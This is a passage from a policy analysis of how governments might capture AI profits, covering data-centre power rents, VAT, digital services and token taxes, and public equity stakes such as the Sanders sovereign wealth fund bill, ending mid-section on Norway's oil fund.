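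The extra profit from an early grid connection is a location-specific rent. Taxing it does little harm as long as the state takes no more than the rent, but the rent is hard to measure. A property or electricity tax charges the same rate whether power at a site is scarce or plentiful. The state could instead auction new grid connections, and developers' bids would show what an early connection is worth to them. If utilities connect whoever asks first and charge only the cost of the connection, the developer or the landowner keeps the rent.

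Scarcity has already changed the politics of taxing data centres. Virginia's data centre operators used to defend their tax exemption by threatening to leave, according to E&E News. Senate Democrats pushed for the electricity tax partly because other states were considering their own restrictions, which made the threat less convincing. In early 2026 Microsoft declined tax breaks in St. Joseph County, Indiana, according to Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026).

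States should not count on this rent lasting for decades. Fortune reports that West Virginia has approved districts where data centres can use their own power plants and are exempt from local zoning and electricity rate rules. Utah and Oklahoma have also made it easier for developers to get power. Each new source of supply elsewhere reduces what a company will pay for a connection in Virginia.

Power was less of a constraint until recently. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* estimates that data centres modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, but warns that supply shortages could reverse this. New customers can lower rates by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, but when the grid has no spare capacity, someone has to pay to expand it. Charging data centres for that expansion would be justified even if the state wanted no revenue from AI.

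### Who has the compute, and what does the host gain?

Advanced compute is concentrated in a few places. Northern Virginia alone has 13 percent of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), though much of that capacity has nothing to do with AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group had identified, and China had about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the group had probably found only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

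Several countries want to catch up, and the Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, enough for 25 data centres like the one in the example.

A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre can expect little profit tax from it because, as with the servers in Norway, it can tax only the markup the local subsidiary earns on its costs. If the $10 billion data centre costs $1.6 billion a year to run, including wear on the building and chips, a 15 percent tax on an 8 percent markup raises $19 million a year.

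Building data centres brings in money, but much of it goes straight to equipment suppliers. Data centre operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia in fiscal year 2025, two thirds of it in equipment and software exempt from sales and use tax, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The operators reported 9,395 jobs. That year's tax benefit came to about $207,000 per job, not counting jobs in construction or at suppliers.

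A host can earn more from selling power to a data centre than from taxing its profit. The data centre in the example uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a state-owned utility gains $17.5 million for every cent per kilowatt-hour it charges above its costs. A three-cent margin would bring in almost three times as much as the profit tax. The developer will accept the margin only if the price is still competitive with other sites, so a country whose main advantage is cheap power cannot raise the price very far.

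These sums would also usually amount to less per person in a country than in a county. If the United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, collected as much from data centres as Loudoun does, it would receive roughly $120 per resident.

Hosting can also guarantee local companies access to compute and give the host country some political leverage, since it could cut off the power. But the United States could respond by refusing licences for the next generation of chips, and the ones already installed would be outdated within a few years. A Gulf state that wants a large share of the profits would do better to own part of the data centre, or of the company whose models run there.

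## Can a country tax AI where it is used?

A country can tax what its residents spend on AI even when the seller and the servers are abroad, and most countries can already tax household spending this way through value-added tax (VAT). Taxing a foreign developer's profit is much harder, because tax treaties often forbid it and the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that try. Countries that import their AI have few other options, since the owners, the profits and often the servers are abroad.

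### Why customers are hard to move

Suppose a German design firm pays an American developer $10 million a year for a model. The developer can book the profit in Ireland and run the model in Norway, but the customer is still in Germany. The only sure way to avoid a tax on German sales is to stop selling there. If running the model for this customer costs $4 million a year, the developer would lose $6 million a year by leaving, so it would accept a fairly heavy tax to stay.

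Customers can buy AI through another country more easily than they can move there. A German company with a subsidiary in Dubai could buy its AI there and let staff in Munich use it. A tax based on where users are would still apply, but the tax office would need the company's internal records to collect it. Private customers could use a foreign payment card, though not many would do so to save a few dollars a month.

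### Five taxes on one sale

The table applies five taxes to the design firm's $10 million, assuming the developer charges $10 per million tokens and earns a worldwide profit of 20 percent of revenue. The VAT rate is Germany's, and the other rates are illustrative.

| Tax | Who pays the tax office | Rate | Raised from the $10m | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | The design firm, which then deducts it | 19% of the price | Nothing ($1.9m if the buyers were households) | Takes little of the developer's profit |
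| Digital services tax | The developer | 3% of revenue from German users | $300,000 | US retaliation |
| Withholding tax | The design firm, out of its payment | 15% of the fee | $1.5m | Treaties often forbid it |
| Token tax | The developer | 50 cents per million tokens | $500,000 | Prices fall quickly |
| Profit tax divided by sales | The developer | 30% of the German share of worldwide profit | $600,000 | Treaties, and developers without profits |

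About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Companies charge VAT on their sales and deduct the VAT they pay on their purchases. When a German business buys from abroad, it reports the tax itself and usually deducts the same amount, so Germany collects nothing at that stage. Germany collects the tax later, when a household buys something that includes the business's work.

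When a European household buys AI directly, the foreign developer has to charge the VAT of the customer's country. It can register once for the whole European Union, and it identifies where customers live from evidence such as billing addresses and bank details. A large developer has good reason to comply because it wants to keep selling to companies and public bodies there, but small foreign sellers can ignore the rules more easily.

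VAT usually raises the price customers pay, but it can also take some of the developer's rent. If households will pay no more than $20 a month including tax, the developer keeps $16.81 after Germany's 19 percent VAT.

For banks, insurers and hospitals, VAT already works like a tax on replacing staff with AI. They usually cannot deduct the VAT on what they buy, because they charge none on most of their own services. A German bank that replaces $10 million of wages with $10 million of AI may therefore owe up to $1.9 million in VAT, which it did not owe on the wages.

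Economists disagree about whether AI needs a consumption tax of its own. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover. He expects a special AI tax to hurt innovation and raise consumer prices. Lee Lockwood is open to a token tax. He and Korinek also see more reason to vary consumption tax rates as labour becomes less important. They suggest that governments might tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that people can sell on the black market.

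Britain's digital services tax takes 2 percent of the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. France charges 3 percent, mainly on online marketplaces and targeted advertising. An ordinary subscription to an AI model probably falls outside both taxes, so either country would have to extend its law to collect much from AI developers.

A digital services tax applies to revenue, with no deduction for costs, so it takes a larger share of profit from developers with lower margins. A 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of the profit from a developer with a 10 percent margin, but 5 percent from one with a 60 percent margin. Anthropic would owe the tax even though it had an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026.

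A withholding tax is easier to enforce on a foreign seller because the customer pays it to the tax office. If the design firm owes a fee of $10 million and the rate is 15 percent, it sends the developer $8.5 million and the German tax office $1.5 million. If the contract guarantees the developer the full $10 million, the fee has to rise to about $11.8 million, and the design firm bears the tax.

Treaties limit what countries can withhold. Germany and Britain have treaties with the United States that generally reduce the withholding rate on licence fees to zero. A payment for access to a model on the developer's servers may not count as a licence fee. Many treaties treat it as ordinary business income, which the customer's country cannot tax unless the seller has an office or other fixed base there. In 2021 the United Nations added an article to its model treaty that lets countries withhold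 tax on payments for automated digital services, but it applies only where two countries adopt it.

### Dividing profit by sales

A country could instead tax a share of the developer's worldwide profit equal to the share of its sales made in that country. Suppose a developer makes $30 billion in profit, and 5 percent of its sales are in Germany. Germany would tax $1.5 billion of that profit and, at a 30 percent tax rate, collect $450 million. Selling the model rights to an Irish subsidiary would not change this, because the tax doesn't depend on which subsidiary books the profit. Many American states already divide company profits this way.

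The tax office needs the group's worldwide accounts and reliable figures on where its customers are. A developer could sell cheaply to an independent reseller in another country, which would then supply German customers. To prevent this, the tax office would have to trace each sale to the final user. Without an agreement, other countries might tax the same profit under the existing rules.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a limited version, known as Pillar One. It would apply to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. Countries where customers live would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. The developer in the example has $20 billion of such profit, so these countries could tax $5 billion. Germany could tax $250 million of that and would collect $75 million, half of what a 3 percent digital services tax would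 raise.

Governments published a draft treaty in 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. It cannot take effect without the United States, where many of the largest companies are based, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force there. Even if the treaty took effect, it would raise no money from a developer that was still making losses, however large the developer was.

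Pillar One was also meant to replace digital services taxes, so its failure gave countries a reason to keep them.

### What digital services taxes raise, and what they risk

Britain's tax raised about £800 million in 2024-25, and France's raises around €700 million a year. These are useful sums but less than 0.03 percent of national output in each country. The tax base is also very narrow, with five company groups paying about 90 percent of the British tax in its first year.

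Much of the tax probably falls on local businesses. Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent. Customers may not bear the whole tax, however, because Google sells many advertisements by auction and advertisers can lower their bids.

In theory, a monopolist with no running costs would not raise its price in response to a revenue tax, because the same price maximizes its revenue before and after the tax. But AI models are expensive to run. If a million tokens cost $4 to produce, a developer paying a 5 percent revenue tax must charge $4.21 to cover that cost. The developer would have some reason to raise its price, but one with a large margin might absorb much of the tax.

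The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. As Wossnig recounts, it investigated several of them between 2019 and 2021 and decided on 25 percent tariffs, but suspended them while countries negotiated. In early 2025 Trump ordered the investigations renewed, and Congress drafted a retaliatory tax but later dropped it.

Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025, and within days Canada cancelled its 3 percent tax, hours before companies had to make the first payment. India dropped its levy on online advertising that year, and Wossnig reports that Italy agreed to reform its tax. He concludes that the pressure has largely worked, which seems too strong because Britain and France kept their taxes. Ingham (2026) reports in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* that Britain's was still in force at the end of June 2026.

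On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the tariff would override existing trade deals and that more than a dozen countries have such taxes. Trump complained about European countries that were close to introducing one and said the tariff would follow "if they proceed", but CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* describes the threat more broadly, as covering countries that tax US companies offering digital products and services. It is therefore unclear whether the threat applies to existing taxes.

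Trump may not have the legal power to impose such a tariff immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that he had imposed under an emergency law. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. Another trade law allows tariffs against discriminatory taxes, but only after an investigation.

The tariff threat is still serious because Britain sells the United States roughly £60 billion of goods a year, about 75 times what its digital services tax raises. A government could reasonably give up the tax even if it thought the tariff unlikely. VAT is safer because it applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, although Trump has complained about it too.

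### What could an importing country collect?

Wossnig's simulation is the most detailed comparison of these taxes in a country that imports its AI. It follows 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. The AI's foreign owner charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in the part of the economy that uses AI, or about 13 percent of national output.

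| Tax in the simulation | Revenue, share of output | Domestic capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None of these taxes | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% digital levy on AI | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Wossnig then assumes that the share of computing power inside the country falls from 100 to 20 percent. The digital levy still raises about 3.7 percent of output, and the withholding tax about 3.9 percent. He uses this result to answer the objection that an AI tax only drives business abroad. In his view, the objection is right for a country that taxes its own providers but not for one that taxes what it imports.

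The result follows almost entirely from how Wossnig defines the taxes. He applies the levy to AI value recognised in the country and the withholding tax to the fee leaving it, and neither depends on where the servers are. A 30 percent tax on a fee worth 13 percent of output raises 3.9 percent of output wherever the servers are. Wossnig himself says that the flat result reflects the definition. The point about tax design is correct, but it is not evidence about how companies behave.

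The amounts also depend on a far larger AI sector than any country has today. A 10 percent levy raises 3.7 percent of output only if its base is 37 percent of output. In Britain today, 3.7 percent of output would be around £110 billion, well over a hundred times what the digital services tax raises. Wossnig also deliberately sets the withholding rate, at 30 percent, above what most treaties allow. A 10 percent rate on the same fee would raise 1.3 percent of output.

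Revenue falls when the foreign owner can change where it books the fee. With several taxes combined, the country collects 7.6 percent of output from an owner that doesn't shift its income and 5.3 percent from one that shifts it easily. For a finance ministry, this suggests that rules on recording sales matter more than rules on where servers are located. But Wossnig took the estimate of how readily owners shift income from earlier research on profit shifting, and nobody has measured it for AI.

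He also lets the owner offer less AI when taxes rise. National output then falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5 to 25 percent lower than if the owner did not cut supply. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40 percent, the highest he tests. That does not show that a 40 percent tax would be safe, because the model limits how much damage the tax can do in each period.

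The figures for foreign ownership are even less reliable. In the basic model, the foreign owner can spend its income only on assets inside the country, so it buys up much of the economy. If it instead takes all the income home as goods, it ends up owning nothing, and output is roughly a quarter lower than in the basic model because less money is invested in the country.

In the same model, different taxes work for a country that owns the AI. Inequality is higher there, but ownership does not move abroad, so a wealth tax or a tax on dividends can reach the owners. A 5 percent wealth tax lowers inequality to about the level in the importing country. If Britain imposed the same tax, it would not reach an owner in San Francisco. The ranking of taxes in the importing country stays the same when Wossnig varies the rent from 10 to 40 percent of the value produced with AI, so the contrast between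 the two countries doesn't depend on his choice of 25 percent.

### The token tax proposals of 2026

Most American proposals would tax AI use to help workers who lose their jobs. Mallory McMorrow, while running for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a tax on AI tokens to pay for a workforce fund. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a fraction of a cent for every unit of data that large AI companies process, without saying what fraction. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested 10 percent of what customers pay for tokens, roughly the rate of employers' payroll tax. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that DuckDuckGo was willing to pay it.

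Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, introduced a bill on August 6. It went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The bill would tax companies that develop foundation models or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). Each company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent.

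For a company that sells all its tokens at full price, 3 percent of revenue is always the larger sum. The token measure would presumably matter when a company sells tokens below their usual value, for example as part of an office software package. Osmonbekov explains that the bill also counts some transactions with affiliated companies as revenue. This makes it harder to avoid the tax by selling cheaply to a subsidiary.

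At current revenue, the bill would raise very little compared with payroll taxes. If it covered all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the company would owe $510 million for the quarter, or about $2 billion a year. The United States expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026. Supporters see this as a strength of the design. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong.

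### Per token or per dollar?

Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that anyone can define a token. Casar replies in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. Casar is right, but each company decides how to divide text into tokens. If a developer changes its method so that the same document takes 700,000 tokens instead of a million, the per-token tax owed on it falls by 30 percent even though the customer gets the same service.

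Falling prices are a bigger problem. The table compares a tax of 50 cents per million tokens with one of 5 percent of the price.

| Price per million tokens | Tax at 50 cents per million | As a share of the price | 5% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 cents | 5% | 50 cents |
| $2 | 50 cents | 25% | 10 cents |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 100% | 2.5 cents |
| 5 cents | 50 cents | 1,000% | 0.25 cents |

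The writer Dave Friedman, whose criticisms Wossnig summarises, says that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a $10 price would fall to 5 cents in a year, and the fixed tax would be ten times the price. The average customer's price falls much more slowly, because many customers switch to newer, more expensive models. But even when prices are stable, a fixed tax would be a far larger share of the price of a cheap model than of an expensive one.

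Revenue from a percentage levy rises and falls with spending. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on a billion tokens at $10 per million. If the price falls to 50 cents per million, the same $10,000 buys 20 billion tokens. A 5 percent levy raises $500 in both cases. A fixed tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $500 at the old price and $10,000 at the new one if the company still bought 20 billion tokens. It would almost certainly buy fewer, because the tax would double the new price.

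Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, defend token taxes but also propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill. Their tax would apply where the customer is, so countries without AI companies could collect it too. It would cover only final users and only companies above a revenue threshold. They prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because the latter would be lower for a more efficient model producing the same text. That advantage is limited, since a better model may also need fewer tokens to finish the same job.

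Most of their paper is about catching developers that report fewer tokens than they sell. First, the cloud company that runs the model would compare the reported number with its own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model's software. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably.

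A percentage levy should need much less of this. If a customer pays $1 million, a tax office can check the invoice and the bank payment without knowing how many tokens the model produced. Token records would still help when companies bundle AI with other products, because a developer could charge $30 a month for office software and claim that only $2 of it was for AI.

A percentage levy still falls on costs as well as rent. In the earlier example of the German company, the closed model was priced at $10 million a year and an equally good open one at $4.4 million, and each cost $4 million to run. A 5 percent levy would take about 8 percent of the closed model's $6 million margin but more than half of the open model's $400,000. The company hosting the open model would have to pass on most of the tax, so a country that wants cheap AI has a reason to keep the rate low.

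### Does a token tax favour foreign AI?

Friedman also argues that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidises foreign ones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, says the same and warns that enforcement would require monitoring how people use AI. If the United States taxed every token that American developers sold, a Canadian customer could avoid the tax by switching to a Chinese model. American customers could too, unless the tax also covered foreign sellers.

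A country can tax AI sales to customers within its borders and exempt exports, as VAT does. If the United States did this, American and Chinese developers would owe the same US tax on sales to American customers and no US tax on sales to Canadian ones. The United States would have to collect the tax from foreign sellers, but it could start with the largest ones and the cloud companies that host their models. It would also give up tax on its developers' foreign sales, which a country with large AI exporters may not want to do.

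### Business customers

Whether to tax business use is the most important choice in a token tax. Irwin and colleagues exempt it, as Korinek and Lockwood would. Steyer instead wanted to tax large-scale corporate use but not consumers.

A tax that exempted businesses would miss most of the money, since large customers bring in about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue. It would also do little to slow the replacement of workers, which happens mainly when businesses use AI.

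Like a compute tax, a tax on business use of AI can push companies to work in more expensive ways, such as keeping staff on a job that AI would do more cheaply. People who want to protect jobs may think this worth the extra expense, but as Gordon and Patel point out, a tax that sharply reduces AI use cannot also raise much money.

Business customers are also more mobile than households. If a call centre spends half its budget on AI, a 5 percent levy would raise its costs by 2.5 percent, and the call centre could move to a country without the levy. The same levy would raise costs by only 0.05 percent for a restaurant that spends 1 percent of its budget on AI.

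Even so, an importing country has a better case than the United States for taxing business use, because it has few other ways to tax the developer's rent. A levy of 2 or 3 percent on large foreign and domestic providers would do limited damage and capture some of that rent. Germany would still have to decide whether the revenue was worth a dispute with the United States.

### When there is no sale

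A company that runs an open model on its own servers buys no tokens, so a tax on token sales raises nothing from it. To close this gap, Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That would be hard to apply. If a law firm installs a model and then doesn't replace two clerks who retire, the tax office has to decide whether the model was the reason and put a value on tokens that nobody sold.

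Irwin and colleagues say self-hosted models are one of the unsolved problems in their proposal. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on hardware that can prove what a chip has been doing. This could help with large data centres, but many smaller models run on ordinary computers. Checking those computers would require the kind of monitoring that Luckey warns about, and would probably raise very little revenue.

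A low tax rate gives companies less reason to run their own AI models to avoid the tax. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $50,000 by avoiding a 5 percent tax, which is unlikely to pay for even one engineer to run its own system. At a 100 percent rate, it would save $1 million, and many companies would switch. Companies that already prefer to run their own models for privacy or cost would escape the tax whatever the rate.

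VAT handles this case much better. A law firm that rents a model deducts the VAT on the rent, while a firm that runs its own model has no rental VAT to deduct. Both charge households VAT on the full fee for advice, so the state collects the same VAT on the same fee. A household that runs a free model at home pays VAT only on the computer and the electricity.

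## Would public ownership of AI companies keep the gains?

A government that owns part of an AI company shares in its profits wherever the company books them, and in any rise in its value, even before it makes a profit. Public ownership is therefore well suited to fast-growing developers that pay little tax. But the state gains a windfall only if it gets the shares for less than they are worth, and a law that takes them without payment could push the next generation of companies abroad. Countries without AI companies have to buy shares at market prices, which helps them only if AI does better than investors expect.

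### How a share differs from a tax

The table compares a 20 percent non-voting stake in a developer with a 20 percent tax on the profit it books at home. It leaves out all other taxes.

| What happens | 20% profit tax | 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn profit, all booked at home | $6bn | $6bn |
| $30bn profit, $20bn of it booked abroad | $2bn | $6bn |
| $10bn loss | Nothing now, less tax later | −$2bn |
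| No profit yet, but the company's value rises by $100bn | Nothing yet | $20bn |

A public stake works better than a tax when profits move abroad, because a shareholder in the parent company owns part of every subsidiary. Tax avoidance benefits all of a company's shareholders, but a founder could not cheat a state that holds ordinary shares without cheating the other investors too.

The last row matters most for AI. A 20% stake in Anthropic was worth $193 billion at its May valuation, while a profit tax would have collected nothing for the first nine months of 2026, when the company had an operating loss. But the $193 billion is the current price of profits that investors expect later, so a government that spends it now cannot also count on a fifth of those profits when they arrive.

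If the state pays $193 billion for the shares, it has only exchanged cash for something of equal value. It captures the windfall only if it gets the shares free or at a discount.

### How a stake can shrink

Suppose a company has 100 shares and the state owns 20. If the company issues 25 more, the state's stake falls to 16 percent. The state loses nothing if new investors pay the full price, because it then owns a smaller part of a richer company. If the founders give the new shares to themselves, the state's stake loses a fifth of its value.

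Founders could also have the company license its best model cheaply to another business they own. Shareholders can usually sue over such deals, and other large investors would have the same reason as the state to object. A state that owned shares only in a subsidiary would be more exposed, because the parent could use transfer prices to move profit out of the subsidiary.

Employees can leave and take much of a company's future value with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a state that had owned 20 percent of OpenAI in 2020 would own none of Anthropic today. To guard against this, a state would also need a stake in each new developer.

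Even a valuable stake produces cash only when the company pays dividends or the state sells shares. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, and the share price falls if the state sells a large stake quickly.

### The government's stake in Intel

The US government already owns a large stake in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, with no board seat or right to inside information (Fortune, 2026). It generally has to vote with Intel's board. The $8.9 billion for the shares came from federal programmes to support chip making, so Intel gave up shares for money it had largely expected to receive as grants.

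The stake was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The gain of over $41 billion is more than Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia together owed in federal corporate tax for 2025.

One successful purchase is weak evidence that governments invest well, and the US government also helped Intel after investing in it. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson and Mallaby, discusses a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged other technology executives to consider Intel as a supplier. If customers bought from Intel to please the government, part of the gain came at their expense.

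The government has not turned the gain on its Intel shares into money for public services. Trump thinks it could sell the shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026). Mallaby doubts that it will sell, since the investment was meant to strengthen the company.

Intel accepted the deal in return for federal grants under a law that funded chip factories. AI developers have received no such grants, and a similar deal with them would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Even the Intel purchase faces a lawsuit, on the grounds that Congress must authorise the government to own part of a listed company.

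### The American proposals of 2026

The table compares the Intel deal with three plans for AI companies.

| | Companies covered | How the government gets shares | Who votes them | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (2025) | Intel | Bought 9.9% with grant money | The government, mostly with the board | The Treasury |
| Trump | Large AI companies | Undecided | Undecided | "The American public" |
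| OpenAI | OpenAI and, it hopes, its rivals | Companies donate 5% | Undecided | Households, perhaps through investment accounts |
| Sanders | AI companies with over $200m in yearly AI sales | A tax of 50%, paid in new shares | A commission of seven | The public, through payments and services |

In early June, Trump said that public stakes in AI companies could be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and announced a meeting with the companies. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration (*Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'*). The plan had advanced little by September 28, when TIME (2026) interviewed Trump. Asked about taking a stake, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*).

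OpenAI's offer is just as uncertain. The Financial Times reported in early July that the company had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading developers to do the same. A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea.

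A 5 percent public stake would not transform household incomes. Mallaby calculates that 5 percent of the 12 largest American AI companies, under a definition broad enough to include Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 for each American under 18. The same stake would be worth roughly $4,000 per person across the whole population. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value annually could give each person about $200 a year.

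The Sanders bill, introduced on June 18, goes much further and is the only one of these plans with detailed legal text. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called it a "stupidity tax".

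Governor Gavin Newsom, who opposed California's billionaire tax, has proposed a national billionaire tax and a "public equity" fund for AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*. Together, they would reach both founders and companies.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover developers of large AI models, data centre owners, and makers of AI chips and advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days.

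The fund would receive half of every class of shares. At Anthropic, it would get a share matching the founders' single controlling share, so the founders would lose their majority of votes. With half the votes, the fund could block decisions, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a vote.

Sen. Bernie Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That requires a payout of 5 percent, or $350 billion a year. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. For comparison, Alphabet,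 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia together made $537 billion in pre-tax US profit in 2025.

Cameron points out that companies that paid such dividends would have little left to invest. The payments would also fall with share prices. The senator's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but if their price halved, the $1,000 payment would become $500.

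The tax is also less of a one-time tax than its supporters say, because whenever a covered company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. For example, if a company worth $100 billion and half owned by the fund raised $10 billion by selling new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund as many shares as it sold.

| | Before | After |
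|---|---|---|
| Fund | $50bn | $55bn |
| Existing private shareholders | $50bn | $45bn |
| New investors | None | $10bn |
| Whole company | $100bn | $110bn |

Raising $10 billion costs the existing private shareholders $5 billion, so they will agree only if they expect the project to be worth at least $20 billion. They would not approve a share sale to build a data centre that earned just the normal return, because it would be worth only $10 billion. A mature company could borrow or use its profits instead, but a loss-making AI developer needs to sell shares. The bill would be less harmful if it let companies sell new shares at full price without giving any to the fund, which would reduce the fund's percentage stake but not its wealth.

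### Could companies leave first?

Founders could not escape the levy by emigrating, because it falls on the company. A founder in Monaco would lose half of their shareholding, just as one in San Francisco would.

Companies would also find it hard to leave. The bill would treat a foreign parent as American if the developer's former shareholders owned more than half of it. To avoid this at its May valuation, Anthropic would have needed to merge with a foreign company worth more than $965 billion, and either move its leadership abroad or keep only a small part of its business in the United States. The exception for groups with substantial business in the new parent's country would probably not help, since Anthropic's staff are mostly American.

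Moving part of a company might work better, because this rule applies only when a foreign company acquires substantially all of the developer's property. Suppose Anthropic had put the rights to its foreign sales, worth $386 billion in the earlier example, into a foreign company and given its owners the shares in that company. Anthropic would have owed $81 billion in tax and been worth $498 billion when the levy applied. Its owners would have kept $249 billion of that plus the $386 billion abroad, for a total of $635 billion. That is roughly $150 billion more than the $483 billion or so they would have kept without the move, before any tax of their own.

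The bill might still apply to the foreign company, because it covers any corporation with enough AI sales and does not mention where the corporation is based. The United States could try to collect by threatening to close its market to the company. The foreign company would also depend on the American company for new models, and the public fund would own half of the American company. A large developer could therefore protect some of its value by moving quickly, but it could not move most of that value abroad.

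The bill would take effect 90 days after becoming law, and Congress would probably debate it for months first. An earlier cut-off date, like the one in California's Proposition 40, would make these manoeuvres harder.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Taxes normally don't count as takings, and the bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. AI companies would surely argue that the same rule applies to their shares. The government could reply that the raisin programme regulated a market, whereas this bill uses Congress's power to tax.

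Companies could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax wealth or unrealised gains without dividing the tax this way.

If a court required compensation at market value, the government would owe about $7 trillion for $7 trillion of shares. A smaller tax that companies could pay in cash or shares would probably be legally safer, because it would look more like an ordinary tax. Donated shares would not be a taking, but other shareholders might sue directors who gave away part of the company.

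### What later investors would demand

A levy on existing companies cannot discourage the investments that built them. But the Sanders bill would also apply to each new company once its AI sales passed $200 million a year. A start-up with AI sales of $201 million might be worth $4 billion, so its owners would lose half its value, $2 billion, by growing slightly past the limit.

Start-up investors would demand higher returns. In the earlier example, where nine of ten start-ups fail, the tenth has to return ten times the investment for investors to break even. If the state takes half of the winner and shares none of the losses, that rises to twenty times. If investors see only a one in five chance that the state takes half, they need about eleven times their money, and with a certain 5 percent levy they need 10.5 times.

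Policy analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected the Sanders bill to drive companies offshore. That fear seems exaggerated for Anthropic or OpenAI but reasonable for companies that don't exist yet, since their founders can incorporate abroad.

A government could avoid much of this problem by paying for its shares when companies are young. It would then lose money on the companies that fail, like any other investor, and get a smaller windfall.

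### Why Norway's oil fund is different

Sanders points to Norway as a model. Its fund dates from 1990 and holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

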